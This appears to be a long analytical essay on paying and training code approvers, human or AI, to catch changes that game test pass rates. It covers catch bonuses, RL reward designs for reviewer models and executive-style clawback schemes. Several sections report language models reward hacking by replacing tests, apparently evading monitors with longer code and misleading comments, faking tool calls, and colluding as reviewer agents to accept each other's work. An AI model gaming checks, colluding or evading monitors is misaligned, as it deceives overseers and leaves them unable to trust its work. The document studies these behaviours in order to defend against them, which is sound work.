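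Approvers may start by claiming bonuses for trivial faults that are easy to find, such as a misspelt variable name or a failure on an unusual input that the task never mentioned. Confirmed catches would rise, but backchecks would find no fewer escapes, and authors would fix most rejected changes by editing a line or two. The third party should confirm a catch only if the change passed the tests by avoiding something the task required. The team should also pay only one bonus per change, so that approvers can't earn more by reporting one fault as five.

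Blanket rejection is easier to detect. The approver who rejects all 1,000 changes is right on 5% of them, while one who rejects 30 gaming changes and 10 genuine ones is right on 75%. The warning sign is a perfect score on planted changes and a low share of confirmed rejections, especially if the approver spends only a few seconds reading each change.

It is harder to prevent staged catches, in which the person running a proposer submits an obviously gamed change, the approver rejects it, and the two share the bonus. Rahman acknowledges a similar weakness in his scheme, which stops working if the worker tells the monitor which cases are planted. Staging would show up in the records as an approver whose catches come mostly from one proposer, involve crude tricks and take little time. Assigning approvers at random makes such pairs hard to form.

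The team can also penalise the proposer for each confirmed gaming change, but a larger penalty increases what the proposer would give to stay unreported. Suppose the two sides can trade favours without any loss of value. With a bonus of 10 and no backchecks, the penalty must be at least 10 to make staging unprofitable. The proposer then loses about 10 points on average from a report, including the lost point for passing, while the approver gains only 9 by making it, so a deal to stay silent is still possible.

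Backchecks remove the conflict. With a bonus of 6 and a penalty of 7, the pair loses a point on a staged catch. When the approver reports, the proposer loses about 7.3 points on average and the approver still gains 9, because reporting also avoids the expected backcheck penalty of 3.6. Neither deal is then worth making, which is probably the strongest reason to combine a moderate bonus with backchecks instead of relying on a large bonus.

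Approvers may also learn to look only for the kinds of gaming the team plants. Chen and Howe describe a study in which people often missed a gun that appeared in 1% of images, even though they were also looking for a water bottle that appeared in 44%. Frequent decoys helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare target. If a team plants mostly edited test files, its approvers may get better at noticing those but not hard-coded answers. The sign of this is that approvers catch a high share of planted changes while backchecks keep finding other kinds of escapes.

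### Whether bonuses damage judgement and cooperation

Many experienced engineers would object to paying for rejections. Good reviewers often care about the project, and psychologists have long argued that outside rewards can weaken this motivation. A reviewer who earns 10 points for rejecting a gaming change may come to treat other problems as somebody else's job. Companies seldom pay employees to report wrongdoing, perhaps partly for this reason.

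A bonus can also discourage people from helping each other. An approver who notices a hard-coded answer in an early draft earns nothing by warning the author, who then fixes it, but earns a bonus by keeping quiet and rejecting the change once it is submitted. The Pakistani experiment offers some support for these worries. Bribes rose, and taxpayers under the flexible scheme rated the department's quality lower than taxpayers in units without bonuses did.

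On average across the three schemes, however, the bonuses had little effect on taxpayers' satisfaction, even though they gave officials a strong reason to press taxpayers for more money. That counts against the idea that paying people to enforce rules must damage their relations with the people they check. But taxpayers and inspectors aren't colleagues who work together every day, and the survey of taxpayers can't show whether the inspectors took less pride in their work.

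The objection is more convincing against large payments than against planted changes. Airports use planted threats mainly to give feedback and decide who needs training. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which feedback improved motivation and performance. A team with human approvers could start by telling them promptly whether they caught each planted change, and add a bonus only if they keep missing too many.

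The case for a bonus is stronger when the approver is a model, because a model has no professional pride to lose. But a model can still learn to withhold early warnings if only rejections earn a reward. The team can reduce that risk for both people and models by giving approvers the same bonus for reporting gaming in a draft as for a rejection, while requiring the same evidence and imposing the same penalty on the proposer.

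## Training a model to approve on evidence

A company that trains its own approver can choose what to reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Several of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward r with the others in its group:

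advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. A reward that every attempt earns has no effect, however large it is. A useful reward therefore has to be much higher for good approving than for bad.

### Comparing four rewards

The table shows the scores of four approvers on the running example's 1,000 passing changes. The team pass rate gives a point for each approval, and accuracy gives a point for each correct verdict. The reward for confirmed catches gives 10 points for each one, as in the previous section, and subtracts 1 point for each false rejection. Nine in ten catches are confirmed. Under the evidence reward, an approver with the required evidence gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, while an approver without it loses 1 point for accepting and gets nothing for rejecting.

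| Approver | Team pass rate | Accuracy | Confirmed catches | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Rejects everything unread | 0 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| Reads everything, rejects 30 gaming and 10 genuine changes | 960 | 970 | 260 | 940 |
| Gathers the evidence, then accepts everything | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 900 |

Training on the pass rate rewards an approver for accepting everything. Training on accuracy rewards a careful approver more, but by only 20 points, which random variation between attempts could easily hide. Rewarding confirmed catches better separates the careful approver from one that accepts everything, but most of the difference comes from 50 changes in a thousand, so training needs many examples.

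Under the evidence reward, the careful approver scores 1,940 points more than the one that accepts everything unread, but only 40 more than one that gathers the evidence and ignores it. Once the approver has the evidence, the reward depends only on accuracy and has the same weakness as before.

A developer can reduce this weakness by adding more gaming changes to the training set. An approver rewarded for accuracy learns to reject a change when gaming is more likely than not, but the organisation wants it rejected once the odds of gaming reach 1 to 9. The running example has one gaming change for every 19 genuine ones. If the training set instead has 9 for every 19, or 32% gaming, the two thresholds match, because evidence that turns odds of 9 to 19 into even odds also turns 1 to 19 into 1 to 9. The gap between the careful approver and the one that ignores its evidence then grows from 40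 points to about 370. This assumes that the model applies the same standard of evidence to real work, where gaming is rarer.

### The reward in PROVE

PROVE, the training method by Luo and colleagues, is a direct test of an evidence reward. It uses Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, in which an agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log. The agents still see the game's usual scores for accurate verdicts. Training ignores those scores and uses these instead:

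| Complete log received? | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

A text comparison determines whether the log arrived. It removes the spaces, cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear exactly in the partner's messages.

Luo and colleagues' third proposition is that, under this reward, neither accepting everything nor rejecting everything is the best policy when the log can be sent. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, however likely the work is to be correct. The developer therefore doesn't have to keep raising a penalty as proposers improve, which was the problem with rewarding accuracy. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1, more than the 0 for rejecting work unread.

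The proposition doesn't guarantee that the approver will read the log carefully. An approver that has the log and is right with probability a earns an average of 2a − 1 points. If its partner's work is correct 87% of the time, the approver can average 0.74 points just by accepting everything that comes with a log.

### Giving each call its own reward

One run of the game contains hundreds of calls to the model but only two verdicts per episode. Suppose an agent plays the same three episodes four times and never receives a log. In three runs it rejects twice and then accepts, for a total of −1. In the other run it rejects once and accepts twice, for a total of −2. The three runs that total −1 are above average, so training on these totals would reinforce everything in them, including the acceptance at the end.

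PROVE instead compares each call with the same call in the other runs. In the second episode, this makes rejection more likely and acceptance less likely. In the third, all four runs accepted, so their rewards are equal and training changes nothing. The method can correct a verdict only if the model sometimes gets it right.

A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it can affect the evidence each agent has. The private note at the end of an episode gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, because agents often relaxed the rule in a note before they broke it.

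Each agent also has its own task to solve, using the same weights, and the calls it makes while solving it earn +1 if its answer is correct and −1 otherwise. To see whether this was necessary, Luo and colleagues trained a second model without the task reward and compared the two after four updates:

| Training | Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
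| None | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| PROVE without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| PROVE | 8.3% | 86.7% |

Training only the reviewing calls also changed the weights that the agents used for their own work, and nothing in the reward kept that work from getting worse. Luo and colleagues could prevent this by rewarding correct answers. If a software team instead rewarded passes on its visible tests, it would encourage the model that also does the reviewing to game those tests.

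### What PROVE changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, then tested it on ten-episode runs with ten task sequences it had not seen. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their tasks, compared with 87.0% before training, a difference chance could easily explain. With a reworded rule or different message limits, both agents accepted without the log in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with at least 40% for the untrained model.

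A company may buy its proposer from another developer, so a trained approver may have to work with an untrained partner. When tested with such a partner, the trained approver accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

The trained agents got more feedback that their rejections were wrong, because they rejected more often, but they were less likely to relax the rule in response. The untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time after such feedback, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance without the log in the next episode. After training, the figures were 32% and 9%. In the one episode where two trained agents both gave in, one had earlier considered whether to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

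These results show that the agents learned to follow the rule. Whether they became better at spotting bad work is less clear. The table sets the earlier counts for untrained agents beside those for trained ones, and adds the version of the game in which the log could be sent:

| Work under review | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, log too long to send | 124 of 174 | 10 of 174 |
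| Wrong, log too long to send | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Correct, log could be sent | 169 of 174 | 159 of 172 |
| Wrong, log could be sent | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

When the log was too long to send, the trained agents stopped bad work by rejecting almost everything, as the rule required. When the log could be sent, which is closer to code approval, they still accepted wrong work in 15 of 28 cases, compared with 18 of 26 before training, a difference that could easily be chance. Once an agent had the complete log, it accepted the work about 92% of the time both before and after training, as one would expect from a reward that encourages gathering evidence more strongly than using it.

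When the log could be sent, the trained agents also accepted without it in 33.0% of verdicts. More than a third of these cases were technicalities, in which a complete log had arrived but with different formatting.

All of these results come from one game, ten test sequences and what appears to be a single training run of the full method. The published confidence intervals cover variation between the sequences but not between training runs.

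### What would count as evidence for code

Luo and colleagues say their method needs a rule that specifies the required evidence, and a check outside the agents' control that it arrived. One of their examples is a rule to approve code only after the tests pass. That rule would do nothing against gaming, because every gaming change has passed the tests. The evidence has to cover something the pass signal leaves out, and a machine has to be able to check that the approver has it. Some candidates are:

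| Evidence | How a machine could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The approver opened every changed file | Read the file system's log | It may have noticed nothing |
| The approver ran the change on new inputs | Compare the test runner's log with the visible tests | The inputs may be trivial |
| The change passed a hidden set of tests | Check the evaluator's signed report | The hidden tests may have the same gaps |
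| The code has a proof that it meets a formal specification | Run a proof checker | The specification may not match the task |

New inputs seem the most useful of these for ordinary software. An approver that reads the task and tries a few cases the tests don't cover has a good chance of exposing a hard-coded answer. The second row alone would still reward an approver for running the same pointless input on every change, so the training set should include planted changes that only a relevant input exposes.

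Proofs are the strictest form of evidence, but a system that checks them can still accept wrong answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) trains a model to solve mathematical problems and uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to decide which answers to reward. Only 84.5% of the answers that its full system accepted were correct, because of errors in the steps before the proof check.

The log also has to come from a system that neither the proposer nor the approver can edit. Luo and colleagues report that METR's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face found that OpenAI's agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not change.

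### Training reviewers against authors

Another way to make an approver look for faults is to reward it for finding them and reward the proposer for avoiding them. Researchers were using related methods by 2024. In prover-verifier games, a verifier learns to judge solutions from provers, some of which are rewarded for getting a wrong answer accepted. Other researchers trained critics on code into which people had inserted bugs.

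Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, apply the idea to two models that start from the same weights and then train separately. The coder writes a function, and the tester reads it and writes five tests for it. A program runs these tests on a correct reference solution and discards those that fail to run or repeat another test. If the tester has predicted the wrong output for an input, the program corrects it. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns

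½ × (share of valid tests) + ½ × ½ × (old pass rate − new pass rate + 1).

The old pass rate covers tests that earlier solutions failed, and the new pass rate covers the tester's latest ones. If the coder passes 70% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, the term in brackets is 1.3. If it passes 90% of the new ones instead, the term is 0.8, so the tester gets a larger reward for harder tests.

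The reference solution serves much the same purpose as the penalty for false rejections in the previous section. Without it, the tester could earn a high reward by writing tests that no correct program would pass. Developers would need reference solutions only for training. For an approver, they could use old tasks whose fixes people have examined closely.

Wang and colleagues report that their coders matched or beat coders trained on human-written tests. On their combined measure of test quality, a trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 15.29, slightly higher than an untrained model with 7 billion, which scored 14.72. The experiments used short, self-contained functions, so they don't show whether the method works on changes to a large program.

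They kept the models separate because they expected a single model to collude with itself. A model that wrote both the code and its tests could make the tests easy, because its gain as coder would offset its loss as tester. This is plausible, but their single-model comparison hid the code from the tester to prevent collusion, so it doesn't show how often collusion happens.

Single-model training has related problems. *V1* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and to score pairs of solutions. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the solver may learn to submit empty answers, because they are easy to mark as wrong and so earn the verifier a high reward. This resembles the staged catches in the previous section, except that one model plays both roles. *V1* also describes verifiers that learned to give every solution a middling score, and prevents this by rewarding only scores within 0.2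 of the correct score.

Developers who want a model to produce planted changes face a similar difficulty. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model inserts bugs into real projects and also learns to repair them. With a basic prompt, its bugs became superficial one-line edits that taught it little. Planted changes this simple would give an approver little practice in spotting subtler gaming.

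### Training coder and reviewer together

If the proposer and approver each have their own reward, those rewards don't need to be opposed. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs a set of solutions against a set of tests and calculates separate rewards for the coder and the tester from the same results.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MarsRL*, do this for mathematical problems with a solver, a verifier and a corrector. The verifier earns a reward only if its own judgement is correct. They explain that a shared reward for the final answer would reinforce a false alarm when the verifier wrongly reports an error in a correct solution and the corrector still returns the right answer.

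Before training, checking and correcting lowered the score on one mathematics benchmark from 86.5% to 85.6%. After training, the solver alone scored 91.1%, and checking and correcting raised this to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version with a shared reward, so these gains don't show how much the separate rewards helped. The verifier learned to detect errors better when its training examples were weighted towards wrong solutions. That supports training an approver on a higher proportion of changes that game the pass rate than it will see at work.

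Training only the verifier and corrector also improved the solver, and by more than training the solver did (90.4% against 89.5%). This seems to conflict with PROVE, where training only the reviewing calls made the agents worse at their own tasks. The difference may be because judging a mathematical solution takes much the same skill as writing one, while checking that a log has arrived takes different skills from the agents' own tasks. If the reviewer and proposer share weights, a developer should therefore measure how review training affects the proposer.

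The verifier's reward must also come from something better than the visible tests. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a critic to predict whether code will pass when run. This works well for training a coder, and they report improvements on eight benchmarks. But an approver trained to predict the visible tests' results would learn to accept changes that game the tests, since those changes pass.

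Letting a model's own verdicts set its reward is riskier still. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model being trained to follow instructions such as a word limit. The model wrote an answer, judged it against a checklist and earned a reward for each item it marked as satisfied. Training could raise this reward by improving the answers or by making the judgements more lenient. After 400 steps, the model's real score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse.

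They limited the collapse by continuing to train the model on answers with known labels, adding clear-cut cases from its recent work, and penalizing "yes" votes on items in answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0%, but they tested these fixes for only 100 steps, so the collapse might have returned later. Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge also prevented the collapse, but the score stayed at about 74%. A larger separate model with fixed weights raised it to 85.0%.

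### Whether a shared reward makes reviewers passive

There is little direct evidence that a shared training reward makes a reviewer stop contributing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists two related problems: free-riding, in which an agent does almost nothing but gets equal credit, and verifier collusion, in which a verifier from the same family as the model it judges drifts along with that model.

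*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on passivity. After a planner and a reasoner trained on a shared reward for the final answer, the reasoner often left its turn blank or repeated the planner. It had less influence on the next step, and the pair's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the training formula, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter run counts twice as much, so training favours short runs, and a passive reasoner makes runs shorter. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem, so the shared reward may explain some of what remained. Developers training an approver should check for the same effect if a rejection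 leads to another round of review, because the formula would then favour accepting the first version.

Sharing a reward doesn't always make agents passive. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward and lets them develop their own roles. It also cites video-game experiments in which agents with a shared team reward did as well as those trained with more elaborate ways of dividing credit. A shared reward may suit those games better than it suits approvers because the researchers wanted the agents to win, whereas a pass rate counts a change that games the metric as a success.

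Dividing a flawed reward more carefully may help the agents that write the code. Andrew Park tested this in an unreviewed student project at Stanford, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model wrote code together, and a weaker model scored their work without seeing the tests. Park measured how far the weaker model's score exceeded the true pass rate:

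| How the agents shared the reward | Weaker model's score | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each received the full team score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each received a separate grade | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Each received the difference it made to the team score | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Park calculated an agent's difference by replacing its contribution with a new sample and scoring the work again. The results come from 50 test problems and five training runs per method. None of the agents was a reviewer, and the method wouldn't fix the incentive of an approver trained on the pass rate. Rejecting a change that passes by gaming the score makes the team score one point lower than accepting it would, so the approver's credit for stopping the change is still negative.

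### When verdicts train the proposer

So far, the proposer's reward has come from tests or known answers. A developer can also use the approver's verdicts to train the proposer, which gives it an incentive to stop gaming. The effect depends on how accurate the verdicts are and how training uses them.

Researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by training it to solve programming problems. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests, so the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. It almost never tried this before training. It had learned to do so within about 100 steps of ordinary training, and by the end it gamed about 79% of the test problems.

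The researchers then added a monitor that flagged suspected gaming. In some runs, a flagged solution lost as many points as a correct one earned. In others, they left flagged solutions out of training, which they called screening. They ran each setup three times.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced gaming to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly less effective because it gave the model no reason to avoid gaming. It removed solutions that depended on replacing the tests, but the model still tried to replace them alongside correct answers, and did so increasingly often.

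The researchers also made the perfect monitor less reliable by reversing some of its verdicts. At 90% accuracy, one of the three penalty runs still learned to game, and the average rate was 15%. The cause was a penalty that was too small. A correct solution earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, while a gaming solution that the monitor caught kept only the 0.5. On average, gaming earned

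0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points,

which was more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A model that couldn't solve a problem therefore still did better by gaming. If R is the reward for passing and the monitor catches a share s of gaming, the penalty has to exceed R/s. At 90%, that is 3.3 points. An approver that catches 60%, as in the running example, would need a penalty of 5. Merely taking back the reward for passing is not enough unless the approver catches everything.

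Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. A probe that read the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on its output stopped gaming in all three runs. A language-model judge was right only about half the time, yet it flagged 85% to 95% of the gaming, and penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection. With screening, the same judge failed to stop gaming in two of three runs.

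However, the judge raised many false alarms, so training also penalized honest solutions and the model became worse at programming. At equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more programming ability than penalties did. A developer might therefore use penalties when the approver's false rejections are rare and be more cautious when they are common. This rule is tentative because each setup had only three runs, and results differed widely between runs.

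Some models also seemed to learn to get past the monitor. In runs where gaming took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one run, the solutions became much longer, and the monitor was less accurate on long solutions. In another, the model added more comments, some of which misdescribed the code. There were too few runs to show that the models had learned to evade the monitor, but a team should keep some checks out of the proposer's training to tell whether this is happening.

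An approver that accepts everything also prevents the proposer from learning. *Sci-CoE* (2026) makes this point about a solver whose reward is the share of checks that accept its answer. If every check accepts every answer, all attempts earn the same reward, so the solver learns nothing from them even though its average score is perfect.

Occasional checks against the truth can help, but how many a developer needs depends on what errors the approver makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with verifiers that made systematic mistakes. When the mistakes only stalled progress, using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly fixed the problem. When they made performance collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it required a perfect verifier in every second step.

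## Deferred pay and clawback for approvals

An approver usually gets paid long before anyone knows whether its approvals were sound. A hard-coded answer may work until a customer enters a value that the tests never used, and that can take months. A team can allow for this delay by deferring part of the reward, which means holding it back until a set period has passed. If an escape comes to light in that period, the team can cancel some of the deferred money, which is called malus. Clawback means taking back money already paid. Malus is easier to enforce, because by the time of a clawback the approver may have spent the money or left the company.

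### Laws for executives and bankers

The best-known clawback laws apply to company executives. Section 304 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies when a company has to correct its published accounts because of misconduct. Under the text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7243*, the chief executive and chief financial officer must give the company any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling its shares in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts. The section doesn't specify whose misconduct it has to be. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that executives have to repay even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

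The SEC's Rule 10D-1 drops the misconduct requirement. According to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a listed company that restates its accounts must recover excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers for the previous three financial years. An executive who received a $500,000 bonus but would have received $350,000 under the corrected figures owes $150,000. JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* adds that the rule applies regardless of fault and covers "little r" restatements, which correct smaller errors, as well as "Big R" ones.

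Recovering the excess makes sense if the aim is to stop executives from keeping money they didn't earn. It is a weak deterrent, because an executive who gets caught loses only the excess and one who doesn't get caught keeps it. If a team took back only the reward for approving a change that turned out to be gaming, a self-interested approver would still approve changes it knew were gaming.

British bank rules rely more on deferral. They cover material risk takers, the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risk. *PS21/25* (2025), issued jointly by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cut the minimum deferral period to four years for all of them. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* explains that the minimum had been as long as seven years for higher-paid senior managers, who then had to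 keep any shares they received for another 6 to 12 months. A bank must now defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, which is £468,000 on a £1 million bonus.

The regulators chose four years partly because they found, in their own analysis, that about 70% of harmful outcomes emerged within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. One bank or trade group had asked for three years on the grounds that most problems appear by then.

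Four years of deferral protects less than it sounds, however, because the rules let banks pay senior managers in instalments from the start. If the £468,000 is due in four equal yearly payments, the bank will have paid three quarters of it after three years, when most of the harmful outcomes are still undiscovered. The PRA expects other rules to make up for this. Banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and they may cut deferred pay from other years if they have already paid out the relevant year's. Clawback periods also last longer than the deferral period.

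### Auditors with their own pay at risk

None of these laws targets auditors, but some audit firms defer their partners' pay. In September 2014, after a series of scandals, KPMG's Dutch firm decided to spread partners' profit shares over several years and to reverse them if problems came to light, according to DutchNews' *KPMG Nederland overhauls partner bonuses, supervisory board* (2014). That month, a working group of the Dutch accountants' professional body, the NBA, proposed a similar scheme for every firm that audits public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks.

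Measure 3.5 of the NBA's *In the public interest* is detailed enough for a software team to borrow from. Each audit partner sets aside about a sixth of their income for six years, until the balance equals one average year's income. The partner can lose some or all of it if their culpable conduct led to a false audit opinion that harmed society. The firm's supervisory board sets the amount based on how serious the mistake and the harm were, and should also consider the roles of the partner who reviewed the audit's quality and of other team members. The forfeited money goes towards improving audits, so the other partners don't gain from a colleague's loss.

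The NBA calls this a clawback, but by the definitions above it is deferral with malus, because the partner forfeits the money before receiving it. The trigger is also narrower than a restatement, because a company may have to correct its accounts even if its auditor did nothing culpable.

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, reviewed the scheme in 2025. Its report, *Quality as a source of an appropriate remuneration policy* (2026), found that most of the six firms that audit public-interest entities had introduced a clawback but had rarely used it. The AFM likes the incentive but warns that firms may respond by avoiding riskier clients. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU, 2026) summarises a study of eight other audit firms, all of which had explicit pay penalties for poor quality by 2017. Some could also recover pay if they later discovered an audit failure.

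In *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), Tjibbe Bosman studied how the clawback affected partners' behaviour. Partners subject to it took on fewer clients and less risky ones. They spent longer on their audits at first and issued more modified opinions (those with a reservation or warning attached). Audit fees and partners' incomes rose, and some clients moved to less competent auditors. Bosman found little evidence that the audits got better.

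This is the closest evidence to an approver's situation, and it is discouraging. The partners reduced their risk mainly by choosing whom to audit. An approver that gets changes at random can't do that, so it might read them more carefully. It might also just reject more of them, much as the partners issued more modified opinions.

### What clawbacks changed for executives

The evidence on executives looks better at first. In *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (2012), Chan, Chen and colleagues studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Afterwards, these companies restated their accounts less often, investors treated their reported earnings as more reliable, and auditors saw the companies as less risky to audit.

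Fewer restatements could mean that companies make fewer errors or just that they admit fewer. An executive who will lose a bonus when the accounts change has a reason to resist changing them. In an online experiment, Pyzoha asked 60 chief financial officers, controllers and treasurers how they would respond if an auditor proposed a restatement that would trigger a clawback. In some conditions, those with more of their pay in incentives were about 40% less likely to agree to the restatement. *The Effects of Clawbacks on Auditors' Propensity to Propose Restatements* raises the possibility that auditors also propose fewer restatements to avoid upsetting the executives who would have to pay.

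A later study by some of the same researchers, published in 2015 and described in *Clawback provision adoption, corporate governance, and investment decisions*, found that companies with clawbacks adjusted their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as when to spend money. The total amount of adjustment did not fall. Chan, Chen and Chen (2013), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on bank loan contracting*, note that managers may cut research spending to reach an earnings target. Banks still seem to have found the accounts more useful, since they charged companies with clawbacks lower interest and wrote more loan terms that depended on reported figures.

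Companies that adopt a clawback voluntarily may already be improving their accounting, so it is hard to tell whether the clawback caused the improvement. In the experiment described in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Clawback Provision Strength and Discretion*, which avoids this problem, people reported more honestly when they could lose their performance pay. Together, the studies make it plausible that a clawback discourages the specific behaviour that triggers it, but they give much less reason to expect better work overall. A team should therefore expect approvers to avoid escapes that somebody could trace to them, and watch for what they do instead.

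### How long to hold the money

Under the earlier decision rule, an approver that earns one point for each approval and nothing for a rejection will refuse a change it knows is gaming only if its expected loss from approving it, dL, exceeds one point. With deferral, d includes only the escapes that someone finds and traces to the approver before the team releases the money.

Suppose that half of all escapes surface within six months, at a constant rate, so that half of the remainder surface in the next six months. If the team can trace half of those to an approver, a window of m months gives

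d = 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−m/6)).

The minimum loss is 1/d points. A stricter target is for the approver to reject any change with at least a 10% chance of being gaming, the organisation's threshold in the running example. This requires a loss of 10/d points.

| Window | Escapes found | Found and traced (d) | Loss that deters approving known gaming | Loss that gives a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
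| 3 months | 29% | 0.15 | 6.8 points | 68 points |
| 6 months | 50% | 0.25 | 4.0 points | 40 points |
| 12 months | 75% | 0.375 | 2.7 points | 27 points |
| 24 months | 94% | 0.47 | 2.1 points | 21 points |

Extending the window from 3 months to 12 cuts the required loss by more than half. Extending it to 24 months reduces the loss only a little more and makes the approver wait another year, so 12 months looks reasonable. Better records may help more than a longer window. If the team could trace every escape it found, a 12-month window would give d = 0.75 and a minimum loss of 1.3 points.

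A team should check the assumption of a constant rate against its own history of bugs. In the British bank figures, 70% of harmful outcomes surfaced within four years. At a constant rate, about 59% would have surfaced within three years, but fewer than half did. Problems there seem to have stayed hidden for a while and then emerged faster, so a short window would have missed more of them than the formula predicts. The figures also leave out harm that nobody has discovered yet.

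The team should release the money all at once. If it pays out a twelfth each month, modeled on the bankers' schedule, the approver has less and less to lose as the window goes on. The average loss is then the same as if d were about 0.24, and the nominal loss has to exceed 4.1 points instead of 2.7.

### How much to hold back

The approver can't lose more than the team has held back, and this cap can remove the incentive to read. Consider two approvers, each handling the 1,000 changes in the running example. One accepts everything and lets in 50 gaming changes. The other reads the changes, rejects 30 gaming and 10 genuine ones, and lets in 20. The team uses a 12-month window and sets the loss at 27 points for each traced escape, up to the amount it has held back from that month's pay. On average, they end up with:

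| Share of pay held back | Approver that reads nothing | Approver that reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 points | 960 points |
| 20% | 800 points | 790 points |
| 50% | 540 points | 760 points |

With 20% held back, the careless approver loses its entire 200-point balance. The careful approver loses nearly all of its balance, because the team traces seven or eight of its 20 escapes. Since it also did the reading, it ends up slightly worse off than the careless one. Holding back half makes reading worthwhile, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

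A team could draw penalties from the whole year's balance instead of one month's. Deferring 20% of each month's pay builds a balance of about 2,400 points by the end of the first year, which is enough for a heavy penalty after a single disastrous approval. The larger balance helps much less with routine escapes, since a year's worth of them draws on it. A new approver also has almost no deferred pay to lose in the first few months. The Dutch scheme deals with this by letting partners deposit the full amount at the start, but that is hardly practical for a software engineer.

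Reducing the reward for approvals works better. If the team pays nine tenths of the approver's income as a flat salary and a tenth for approvals, every loss in the calculation shrinks in proportion. Holding back about 5% of total pay would then cover the average losses of the approver that reads nothing. But the smaller amounts also give the approver less reason to spend time on inspections, so the team would still need planted changes or bonuses for confirmed catches.

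A held-back reward should depend only on the approver's verdicts. Bank rules require at least half of a bonus to be paid in shares or similar instruments, which ties bankers' pay to the bank's long-term health. Paying an approver in shares would partly restore the reward they have in common with the proposer, because the share price may rise when the company ships more. Cash with interest is better, and the interest partly compensates the approver for waiting.

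### What triggers a loss and who decides

Rule 10D-1 applies regardless of fault, while the Dutch scheme requires it. Under a no-fault rule, a careful approver can lose a lot of money for missing a well-hidden trick. Requiring fault avoids this, but the team then has to prove carelessness, and if it can't, a careless approver keeps the reward for the bad approval.

A team could combine them. The approver would return the point for any approval later confirmed as an escape, whatever the reason. It would lose the other 26 points only if the record showed that it skipped a required check or ignored a fault it could see. The careful approver above would then return seven or eight points on average. Even with only 20% held back, it would keep about 950 points, compared with 800 for the approver that reads nothing. So with a test of fault, a smaller balance is also enough. The required checks have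 to be good, though, because an approver can open every file without thinking about any of them.

The steps after a suspected escape might look like this:

1. Somebody outside the proposing team confirms that the change was gaming, with a test that the task clearly required it to pass.
2. The team freezes the approver's balance for the month in question, and only that month, until it has a decision.
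3. A panel with no stake in the money compares the approval record with the required checks and decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days.
4. The approver sees the evidence and can appeal to reviewers who have not taken part.
5. Any forfeited money goes into better tests or more backchecks.

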